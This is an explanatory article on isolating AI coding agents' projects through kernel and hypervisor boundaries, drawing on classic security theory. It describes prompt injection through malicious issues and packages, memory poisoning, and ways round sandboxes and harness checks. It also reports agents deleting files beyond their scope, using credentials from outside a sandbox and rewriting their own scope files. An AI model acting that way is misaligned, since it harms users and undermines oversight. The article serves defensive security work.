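# Hard process isolation between AI agent projects as a security measure

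## Agents, projects and two ways to keep them apart

Hard process isolation is a security measure for AI agents that work on more than one project. It gives each project its own operating-system user account, container or virtual machine. The operating system, rather than the agent's own software, determines which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach from inside that project. The measure is meant to stop an agent from carrying one client's data, an attacker's instruction or the effects of a mistake from one project into another. The usual alternative is a rule in software, such as a list of permitted commands or an access token that opens only certain code repositories. Many systems combine the two, and people disagree about how much to rely on each.

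### Agents, processes and inherited authority

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools such as a shell (a command line), a file editor or a web service. The program around the model is called the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as follows. The harness combines the user's request, the session's history, descriptions of the tools and any stored memory into one text, which it gives to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit.

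Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, \mathbf{M}_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the next action, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of every action and result so far, and $\mathbf{M}_t$ is memory that persists from one session to the next. Nothing in the formula identifies which project a piece of text came from. If a session moves from one client's code to another's, both are in the record, and both affect the model's next action.

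A project here is a body of work with its own files, credentials, memory and level of trust. A typical project is one client's code repository.

When the harness runs a tool, it usually starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory, open files and network ports. To read a disk or open a connection, a process must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses the request. Processes date back to time-sharing machines, where many programs had to share one computer. Pirch and colleagues point out that their designers wanted them mainly for utility, and that security was a by-product. For example, if a script runs several programs in a row, none of them can read another's memory.

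On an ordinary desktop system, though, the kernel controls access to files mostly by the user account that a process runs under, and a process passes its account on to every process it starts. So when the developer starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a test suite, all of them act as the developer. They normally also inherit the developer's environment variables, which are named settings where people often keep secret keys. User accounts were designed to protect one person's files from another person, not to keep one person's jobs apart. For a long time there was little need for that, since programs mostly did what their user intended. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers, starts from the fact that a coding agent runs command-line tools with all of its user's permissions.

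### One developer, three projects

A developer might use one agent for client A's code, client B's code and a personal folder of letters and tax papers. The agent has one token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The token works like a password and lets the agent act in the developer's name on both clients' repositories. The agent also has one memory store, where it keeps notes between sessions. All three projects share a harness process and a user account.

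The developer asks the agent to fix a bug in client A's code. The agent's reach, which engineers often call its "blast radius", is everything it could read, change or contact if an attacker fully controlled it. The task does not limit that reach. It includes client A's folder, client B's folder next to it, the tax papers, the hidden folders that hold login keys for other machines, and the start-up file that the shell will run the next time the developer opens a terminal. The token extends it to client B's repositories on GitHub, even ones the developer never downloaded. The agent can also read and write to the memory store and connect to any address on the internet.

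### Who enforces what

A hard process boundary is a separation enforced by the kernel or by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It holds whatever the agent inside does, as long as the enforcing layer has no exploitable flaw. The developer could put client A's folder in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, where client B's folder would not exist. A container is lighter and gives a group of processes their own view of files and the network, but it shares the host's kernel.

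With logical access control, software checks each request against a rule. The harness may ask the user to approve a command, GitHub checks what a token permits, and a database can restrict every query to client A's rows. Siu and colleagues describe such rules as a graph, in which user A has an edge to their own calendar but not to user B's.

| | Hard process boundary | Logical access control |
|---|---|---|
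| Enforced by | Kernel or hypervisor | Harness, web service or database |
| Information it works from | System calls, file paths, connections | The request: which command or record, for whom, sometimes for what purpose |
| Typical failure | A flaw in the enforcing layer, or a folder or key that someone let in | A route around the check, a rule that is too broad, a careless approval |

A kernel's file permissions are also rules, so the division is not perfectly clean, but the important difference is where the rules are checked. Suppose the harness forbids any command that names client B's folder, and the agent writes and runs a small script that opens a file there. The harness checks only the command that starts the script, which looks harmless. NVIDIA's testers explain that the harness cannot monitor or control the script once it is running. A kernel-level rule applies to the script as it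 does to every other process.

This weakness is common in practice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers. In one of them, researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and ran the proposals. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass. But lists of forbidden commands are about the weakest kind of logical control. The result is weak evidence about a token's limits, which GitHub checks on its own servers, out of reach of any script on the developer's laptop.

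Hard boundaries can't distinguish between legitimate and harmful uses of the same operation. The kernel can detect that a process has opened a connection to GitHub, but not whether the encrypted bytes are client A's bug fix or client B's source code on its way to a public page. Siu and colleagues give the example of two identically worded instructions to delete a file, where one is routine cleanup and the other is sabotage, depending on who asked and why. Only a control with that context could distinguish between the two. But Siu and colleagues concede that the necessary facts, such as which input caused the model to act, have to be inferred from the workings of a neural network, and that perfect methods for this may not exist. So the advantage of logical controls in judging meaning is, for now, partly theoretical.

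### What can cross between projects

Five kinds of problem can pass from one project to another. They differ widely in what they require of an attacker, and two can occur without one.

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. It is direct when it arrives in the user's own prompt and indirect when it is in something the agent fetches. In the example, a stranger opens an issue (a public bug report) on client A's repository and writes that fixing the bug requires looking through the developer's other repositories and posting a summary in public. The agent reads the issue as part of its job. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a working attack of this kind, in which a malicious public issue led an agent to its user's private repositories. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows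 leak private repositories* (2026) reports a similar flaw in GitHub's own agent feature, which an outsider with no login could exploit by opening a single issue.

The attacker, then, needs control over one piece of text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition built on that assumption. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could read the whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers seldom can, so the organizers treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

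Newer models resist prompt injection better, but unevenly. Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* reproduces test results from July 2026 in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests that August, indirect attacks on three GPT-5.6 models succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time, while direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The tests used different attacks, so their percentages can't be compared directly. None of the rates is zero, and an attacker can post as many issues as GitHub will accept. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) have already found attempts in public repositories,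 including one inside an HTML comment, which a model reading the raw text would see but a person viewing the page would not.

The rate may never reach zero. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to current models not reliably separating trusted instructions from other text, and finds only partial remedies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, arguing that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and that norms strict enough to stop this will also block legitimate flows. This is more an argument about a trade-off than a proof, but it is a reason to plan for attacks that succeed.

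An attack through a malicious dependency relies less on the model's behavior. The attacker needs to get a software package into whatever client A's project installs, and the package's code then runs under the developer's account. Attackers can also combine this method with prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a repository contained no malicious code. Its setup instructions called for a package that failed on first use and told the user to run an initialization command. That command fetched the payload from an internet address record the attacker controlled. An agent that followed the steps gave the attacker a live shell with the developer's privileges, and a single command in that shell could reach client B's folder.

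An agent can also make mistakes or overreach without any attacker involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products ordinary tasks and counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four deleted an old-looking file that held the only copy of a set of production passwords. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what was in scope, but did so in 17.1% of them without that paragraph. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were built to provoke overreach, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in normal use.

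Recent models have improved on a related test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted environment for running code), and most could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

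Poisoned memory or configuration lets a brief compromise last. The attacker needs to write only once to something the agent loads again later: the memory store, a file of standing instructions, or a hook (a command that the harness runs automatically at set moments). In the example, an injection in client A's code leaves a note in the shared memory, and the note takes effect the next week during work for client B. Sometimes the attacker does not need to write to the agent's files. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an outsider got an agent to link its memory file to an online document that the outsider could edit. Instructions later added to that document led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to send unauthorized emails.

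Information from different projects can mix by accident, without an attacker or a dramatic mistake. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that comes across administrator credentials while debugging and later writes them into production code. An agent with two clients' work in one context might as easily reuse client B's unpublished design in client A's repository because it fits. Few measurements exist of how often this happens, partly because standard benchmarks wipe the agent's context between tasks, which removes the information that could leak.

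### After the compromise

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Isolation limits the damage. If the developer gives client A a virtual machine with its own token and memory, the malicious issue will fool the agent just as often. An attacker who succeeds still gets client A's code and can still slip a back door into the bug fix that the developer is about to ship. But client B's files and the tax papers are out of reach, whether the cause is an injection, a bad package or an overly broad cleanup. The article likewise notes that nobody can steal a key from a sandbox if the key never entered it.

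Partial separation protects less than it may appear to. If the developer builds the virtual machine but copies the old token into it, client B's folder on the laptop is safe, but client B's repositories on GitHub are as exposed as before, because GitHub grants access based on the token, regardless of which machine uses it. A shared memory store leaves a similar gap, because a note planted during work for client A will still be there when the developer opens client B's project.

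## What security theory says a boundary can guarantee

A hard boundary is supposed to hold whatever the agent inside it does. Computer scientists worked out what this requires in the 1970s, when people who did not trust one another began to share large computers. Most of their reasoning applies to agents. The main addition since then deals with programs that have wide authority and make choices nobody can predict from their code.

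### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who can run any program. Guards and encrypted phone lines don't stop this person, who already has access. An agent that has shell access and has just read a malicious issue is in much the same position.

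The panel proposed a reference monitor, which is a check on every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program. The permissions form a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed operations (such as read or write) in the cells. Anderson gives three conditions for a mechanism that implements the idea:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change the check can turn it off.
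2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial system, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the supervisor (the core of the operating system), most of which ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the mechanism would not have met the conditions either, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

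Similarly, a harness that checks shell commands checks the command that starts a script but not the files the script then opens. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to a kernel. They also found that in all four agents they tested, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over the input code may be able to tamper with the access check.

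The kernel does better on both counts. A script can't open a file without a system call, and it can't alter the kernel without first finding a flaw. The kernel's weak point is its size, since modern general-purpose kernels are many times larger than the supervisor that Anderson judged too large. The panel already saw a possible way around this, a control program that gives each user a separate virtual machine. Each user can then run a large operating system that the others don't have to trust.

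### Walls and least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a very simple boundary made of two numbers in a special processor register. The base is the lowest memory address that the running program may use, and the bound is how many locations it may use from there. Hardware checks every address against both numbers. If the base is 5,000 and the bound is 1,000, a request for address 7,200 fails. Only the supervisor can change these numbers, and a user's program can enter the supervisor only at planned points. The check doesn't depend on what the program is for or what it has read, so it works the same way on a hijacked program.

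Saltzer and Schroeder also list eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This depends on reliably identifying the source of each request. It also makes shortcuts suspect. For example, if a harness relies on the user's approval of a command an hour ago, the reason for that approval may no longer apply.

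Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges its job needs. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it gives designers a basis for deciding where to put walls. In the running example, the job is to fix one bug in client A's code, so the agent doesn't need client B's repositories, the tax papers or the login keys. The principle doesn't specify what a job needs, though, and this can be hard to list in advance for an agent, because it works out the steps as it goes. A project is a coarser unit than a task, but the developer knows beforehand which files and credentials belong to it.

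Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that designers should list what is allowed and refuse the rest. Lists of forbidden commands do so badly because a mistake in one lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so somebody complains.

### What can leak through a wall

Keeping data from a program is easier than stopping the program from passing on data it already has. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from sending that data to the program's owner.

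Some leaks are obvious, such as the program writing to a file in its owner's directory or sending a message. Others are much less obvious. If the system blocks writing to a file while another program is reading it, a program with only read access can signal one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed. The owner's program can detect the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson gives a procedure that uses three such files to send a stream of bits. The program can also signal by varying how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can observe in the system's performance. With suitable encoding, any nonzero effect is enough, although the signal may be very slow.

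Lampson calls a path like system load a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information. The other two kinds are storage channels, such as files, and legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would close them, but Lampson considers this impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor. The workable rule is transitive, so the system must also confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the supervisor, which must block every channel, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

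The supervisor can mask a covert channel by slowing a program down or generating spurious disk activity, so that the load follows a pattern the customer has set. This is inefficient. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, who concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but covert ones only with an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson's more efficient alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

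Covert channels are less of a concern between separate projects. The agent working for client A never receives client B's data, so the boundary doesn't have to stop it from releasing that data. For client B's secrets to cross, either something on client B's side has to send them or client B's ordinary work has to leave traces that client A's side can measure. An attacker who has planted the same package in both projects could send them. If client B's virtual machine has no internet access and client A's does, the copy in B could signal to the copy in A by loading the processor they share. This attack takes a lot of work, and few attackers would bother with it if the two machines held the same token, because using the token would be easier.

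Legitimate channels are the bigger problem, because the agent needs them to do its job. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that checks who is sending data, for what purpose and where, but not the content or the amount, cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. Such a monitor may be unable to distinguish an honest bug fix from one with client A's passwords hidden in a comment.

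### The confused deputy

Isolation works best when each program acts for one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that acted for both the company and its users. The company kept the compiler in a system directory and let it write files there so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

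More checks inside the compiler would not have solved this. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing the billing file by name would have meant listing every other sensitive file too, and someone would have had to keep that list up to date. As Hardy points out, the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler the extra permission.

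According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which to use. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. Hardy prefers to solve this with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

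Whether an agent counts as a confused deputy depends on who is making the request. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the term broadly: a user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. The stranger who opens a malicious issue fits this definition if the issue counts as the request. Siu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the requester is the authenticated user who started the task. Here that user is the developer, who is allowed to read client B's code, so they would classify the attack as indirect prompt injection. In practice, a check on whether the developer may read that code will pass even during the attack.

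The problem grows when agents delegate to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the job was read-only, and the finance agent's tool makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't determine that text in an email led to the call.

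Tran-Truong and colleagues apply capabilities to such chains. In their design, a capability lists its holder, purpose, permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder's authority can be delegated. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but not a wider one, and revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it. With a read-only capability, the finance agent could not have made the payment. But the design assumes that the attacker can't bypass the monitor or compromise the process that hosts it. An agent with a shell under the same user account might do either, so a logical control like this may need a hard boundary separating it from the agent.

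### The stochastic deputy

Hardy's compiler was at least predictable, since the same request always had the same effect. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that language models break the usual remedies because they aren't. Their setting is a service that keeps many customers' data in one database, such as a booking system for hotels. An agent calls a tool and names a hotel, and the service checks that the agent's credential covers it. They call a deputy stochastic when it meets three conditions:

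1. **Delegated authority.** The deputy has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of that authority to use.
2. **Non-deterministic selection.** Nothing guarantees that the selection is correct. The same input may lead to different choices, and no proof ties the choice to what the requester is entitled to.
3. **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data arrive through the same channel, so anyone who can place text where the deputy will read it can compete with the deputy's real principal.

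The compiler met only the condition of delegated authority. An agent with a broad token meets all of them.

Baig and colleagues think channel confusion makes it impossible to teach a model to check whose authority it is using. The lesson would have to be an instruction, such as "only request data for hotel A", which enters the model's input alongside the attacker's text. Because the input format has no protected place for the instruction, they conclude that neither text has priority. This is probably too strong, since developers train models to prioritize some instructions, and newer models resist injection better. But the argument still holds if training makes the right choice more likely without guaranteeing it.

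Testing can't supply the guarantee either, because it can put an upper bound on the failure rate but can't rule out failure. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent trials about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Over 1,000 similar requests, it would fail about ten times. Real attackers make failures more likely by changing their text until something works.

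Baig and colleagues then work out what one successful injection exposes. With ordinary software, a caller gets the records that it is entitled to and that its code requests. With an agent, the attacker can choose the request, and only the entitlement remains as a limit. Writing $c$ for the caller, $E(c)$ for the set of customers that its credential covers, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ for the records of customer $t$, the result is

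$$\text{Reachable}(c) = \bigcup_{t \in E(c)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

The service checks each request against everything the caller is entitled to, whichever customer the agent was working on. If the credential covers 20 hotels, a request for any of the 20 is valid. In the same way, the developer's GitHub token covers both clients, so an injection during work for client A can reach client B's repositories without the service's check failing.

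Their remedy takes the choice of hotel away from the model. The tool has no field for naming a hotel, the service reads the permitted hotels from a signed credential, and software below the agent applies the limit to every query. This is close to Hardy's solution because it removes surplus authority instead of teaching the deputy to use it well. However, their formal goal only confines an agent to what its credential covers, which is the same union as before. If the credential covers 20 hotels, the agent can read all 20 and the design still meets its goal. Confining an agent to one project requires a credential issued for that project alone.

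### An exposure calculation

A simple model shows how much separation could be worth. Suppose a developer has $n$ projects, and over some period an attacker compromises the agent through any given project with probability $p$. A project is exposed if an attacker can reach its data. If all the projects share one process and one compromise exposes everything, a project stays safe only if all $n$ escape compromise, so its probability of exposure is

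$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If projects are perfectly separated, each one's chance of exposure is $p$, the probability that it is compromised itself. Without separation, compromising any project exposes all of them, so for $n$ independent projects the chance rises to $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For 20 projects and $p = 0.01$, that is 18.2%, compared with 1% under perfect separation. The expected number of exposed projects is $20 \times 0.182$, or about 3.6, compared with 0.2.

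The chance that at least one project is exposed is 18.2% with or without separation, because separation doesn't prevent the initial compromise. In a shared process, a compromise exposes all 20 projects. With separation, it usually exposes only one, and the overall chance that two or more are exposed is 1.7%.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them favor separation:

- **Compromises are independent.** If the same malicious package is in all 20 projects, one event compromises them all, and walls between them make no difference.
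- **The boundary never fails.** If a fraction $q$ of compromises also break through to every other project, exposure becomes $1-(1-p)(1-pq)^{n-1}$. For $q = 0.1$ that is 2.9%.
- **Separation doesn't change $p$.** A developer who trusts the boundary might let the agent run with less supervision. But $p$ would have to rise about eighteenfold to cancel the benefit.
- **Every project has the same $p$.** Suppose instead that one project takes bug reports from the public and has a 10% risk, while the other 19 have a risk of 0.1% each. In a shared process, every project has an exposure of 11.7%, so the quiet projects take on more than a hundred times their own risk.

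Separation can also be partial. The table uses the original figures of 20 projects and $p = 0.01$.

| Arrangement | Exposure of each project | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One shared process | 18.2% | 3.6 |
| Four separate groups of five | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| Full separation, boundary fails in a tenth of compromises | 2.9% | 0.6 |
| Full separation, perfect boundary | 1.0% | 0.2 |

The 1% is only an illustration. Attack success rates from competitions don't give a value for $p$, because they are measured per attempt, and the number of attempts a project faces depends on who can write to it.

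### Shared channels reconnect projects

Full separation means that nothing connects the compartments, which is hard to arrange, though people can easily assume they have done it. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that every shared mechanism "represents a potential information path between users". For agents, the important shared mechanisms are mostly ordinary things such as access tokens, folders and memory stores.

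One way to compute reach is to draw an arrow from one thing to another whenever control of the first lets an attacker read, change or steer the second. A project's reach is then everything that a path of arrows leads to, however many steps it takes. If every arrow works for the attacker, the exposure of project $i$ is

$$P_i = 1-\prod_{j\,:\,i \in \text{reach}(j)} (1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that an attacker compromises project $j$ directly. The product covers project $i$ itself and every project with a path to it. With no arrows between projects this reduces to $p_i$, and if everything connects it gives the shared-process result.

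Suppose the developer builds 20 virtual machines, one for each client, and copies the same GitHub token into all of them. Each machine has an arrow to the token, and the token has an arrow to every client's repositories. Exposure for code on GitHub is back to 18.2%, the same as without the virtual machines. Files that are only inside the machines stay at 1% if the token is read-only. If the token can also write, an attacker can change client B's code on GitHub, and client B's machine may run the changed code after its next download. If only five machines share the token, those five clients have 4.9% exposure, and the expected number of exposed projects is about 0.4, twice as many as with full separation.

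A shared writable folder can do the same damage even without a shared credential. Suppose clients A and B have separate tokens, but their virtual machines both mount the same writable host folder of build scripts. A hijacked agent in client A's machine edits one of the scripts. The next build for client B runs that script with access to B's files and token. If both mounts are read-only and only the developer can change the folder, this attack no longer works.

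A boundary also depends on who can change its permissions. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, someone called O'Hara may have no access to a file now but be able to change the file's permissions, or change who may change them. An agent that can edit its own sandbox settings is in the same position, as is one that can write to the file that defines its scope. Some agents in Baig and colleagues' trials did rewrite their scope files.

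Checking each step separately can miss such paths. Client A's agent may be allowed to write to the shared memory and client B's agent to read it, even though no information should pass from A to B. To catch this, Siu and colleagues trace information back to its original source before comparing it with the permissions. Such tracing is imperfect in practice, so removing the shared store is often simpler.

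Reach describes the worst case, so it includes paths that don't always work. A stolen token works every time, but a note in shared memory helps the attacker only if an agent later follows it. Leaving out the arrows for such notes would still be risky, because nobody can put a firm limit on how often agents follow them.

### From a model to a running system

Each of these guarantees depends on the mechanism working as described, which theory can't establish. Anderson divides the job of showing that a system is secure into proving that the model is secure and demonstrating that the system as built corresponds to the model. The panel hoped that formal program-proving would help with the second part, which is another reason to keep the mechanism small.

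Attacking a system can reveal flaws but can't show that it is secure. Anderson writes that if a team of testers fails to break in, the only conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. None of the teams the panel knew about had failed. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that the goal is a negative one, to prevent all unauthorized use, so a proof would have to cover every possible threat. They add that no one knows how to build a system without flaws.

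A system can also match its model and still enforce the wrong thing. Anderson's model assumes that the hardware works and that the system has identified each user correctly. The monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues designed relies on trusted software to label the data and issue the first capability. If that capability is too broad, the monitor will enforce it as written.

Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't a machine-checked proof, and they list its assumptions. All data must pass through the checked path, the credentials must reflect what the administrator intended, nothing may alter a caller's scope once the system has set it, and the system must never reuse a database connection that still carries another caller's scope. They suspect engineers are most likely to break the last condition, because reusing connections is a standard way to make a database faster. In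 their measurements, opening a new connection for each request took about 640 milliseconds, roughly 21 times as long as a typical query, although their network route accounted for part of the delay.

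## How process boundaries are built

A boundary between projects takes effect when a process requests something from the kernel, such as a file. The common mechanisms differ in how much of the system each project gets to itself and therefore in which shared component an attacker would have to break. To compare them, suppose that in the three-project example a malicious issue has hijacked the agent working for client A, and the agent tries to open a file of passwords in client B's folder.

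### From tool call to system call

A harness that approves a command such as `python fix.py` cannot control which files the script opens, because the script runs in a new process and makes its system calls directly to the kernel. Reading the script beforehand helps only a little, because the script can construct file paths or download more code while it runs.

A separate program could inspect each system call instead, but the file name is in the calling process's memory, where another thread can change it between the check and the kernel's read. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) gives this kind of race as a reason to enforce rules in the kernel.

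The kernel attaches restrictions to each process, and a new process inherits them from its parent. Landlock, a Linux mechanism, lets a process add restrictions to itself but never remove any. If the harness restricts the shell, the same limits apply to Python and the test suite when the shell starts them, and to anything they start in turn, whatever the original command was.

Child processes also inherit settings that they can ignore, such as environment variables. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that tried to block network access by setting environment variables that pointed programs to a dead address. A program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. OpenAI replaced the design with firewall rules.

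Kernel restrictions also have a gap, because they cover a process's descendants but not other programs that act at its request. Docker, a widely used container system, starts containers through a background service with broad authority. A sandboxed command that can reach this service's socket (a local connection point) can request a new container with client B's folder inside. The service becomes a confused deputy, because it is not a child of the command and so isn't bound by the command's limits. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that mounting the socket in a container would give an agent full access to the developer's environment. Landlock has been able to block connections to this type of socket only since the ninth version of its interface.

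### Separate user accounts

The lightest option is to create a user account for each project and run client A's agent under client A's account. When the agent tries to open client B's file, the kernel checks the account against the permissions on the file and every folder above it, and returns "permission denied". The accounts still share the kernel, the network connection and the installed programs. An agent could bypass the separation by exploiting a flaw in the kernel or in any program that runs with administrator rights no matter who starts it, such as `sudo`.

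How well separate accounts protect files depends largely on the folder permissions. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, used to create home folders with mode 755, which gives the owner full access and lets every other account look inside. Client A's account could then read most of client B's files unless someone had tightened the settings. OMG! Ubuntu (2021) reports that version 21.04 changed the mode to 750, which shuts other accounts out. The change applied only to new installations, so machines upgraded from an older version kept their open folders.

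User accounts work as a security boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one (Alpert, 2025). Some tools create an extra account for the agent. *sandvault*, for example, runs agents on macOS under a limited account that can't open the developer's home folder. This protects the developer from the agent, but protecting one client's project from another's takes a separate account for each client.

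An extra user account can also help to limit network access. Wiesen explains that Windows Firewall can block a user account but could not single out the commands that Codex started under the developer's own account. OpenAI therefore created two accounts for Codex's commands, one with a firewall block and one without. By default, neither could have read the developer's profile folder, but OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read whatever the developer can, so the setup program grants that access. A separate check limits writing, but an agent on client A's project can still read client B's files in the profile folder.

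### Rules and views on a shared kernel

Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, can apply different limits to two programs that run under the same account. A launcher starts a program with a profile that lists which operations to allow or deny, and the kernel applies the profile to the program and its descendants. If the profile denies access to client B's folder, an attempt to open a file there fails even though the developer's account owns the file. The programs still share a kernel, and a flaw in it could let the agent bypass these limits.

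Landlock, one of several Linux mechanisms for isolating processes, lets a process restrict its own file access without administrator rights. The process lists the folders it will need, applies the list to itself, and then starts the agent's command. For example, the list might allow reading system programs and both reading and writing in client A's folder. If the agent then tries to open client B's file, the kernel blocks it because no rule covers that file. If several lists apply to a process, all of them and the normal file permissions must allow the access.

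A Landlock list can restrict less than it appears to. It denies only the kinds of access it names as "handled", so a list that handles writing but not reading leaves client B's files readable. The process can still use files it opened before applying the list. Network rules cover ports but not addresses, so allowing port 443 lets the process reach nearly every website.

Older kernels support fewer Landlock rules, and developers disagree about how a sandbox should handle them. Salaün recommends applying whatever rules the kernel supports, and the sample code reports when Landlock is missing but doesn't treat this as an error. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox of the same name for agents' commands, which won't start on kernels without the features it needs. This is safer for keeping two clients apart, because otherwise a developer may not notice that a boundary is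 missing until something has crossed it.

Seccomp filters system calls. It can refuse calls that the agent's commands don't need, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach a flaw in the kernel. But a seccomp filter can't follow the pointer to a file name, so it can't distinguish client A's file from client B's. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* makes the same distinction between seccomp, which filters calls, and Landlock, which controls access to objects such as files.

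Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A mount namespace can contain only the system's programs and client A's folder. If the agent tries to open client B's file, the kernel reports that no such file exists. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up such a view and starts a command inside it. It can also put the command in a network namespace with no outside connection. Whoever configures bubblewrap must still choose what the view contains, because it can also be set to expose the entire disk.

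Salaün cautions that namespaces were not designed for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes manipulate them. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict the type of namespace that bubblewrap needs. Anthropic's instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code, lift the restriction only for bubblewrap. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts it for the whole system, which exposes that part of the kernel to every other program.

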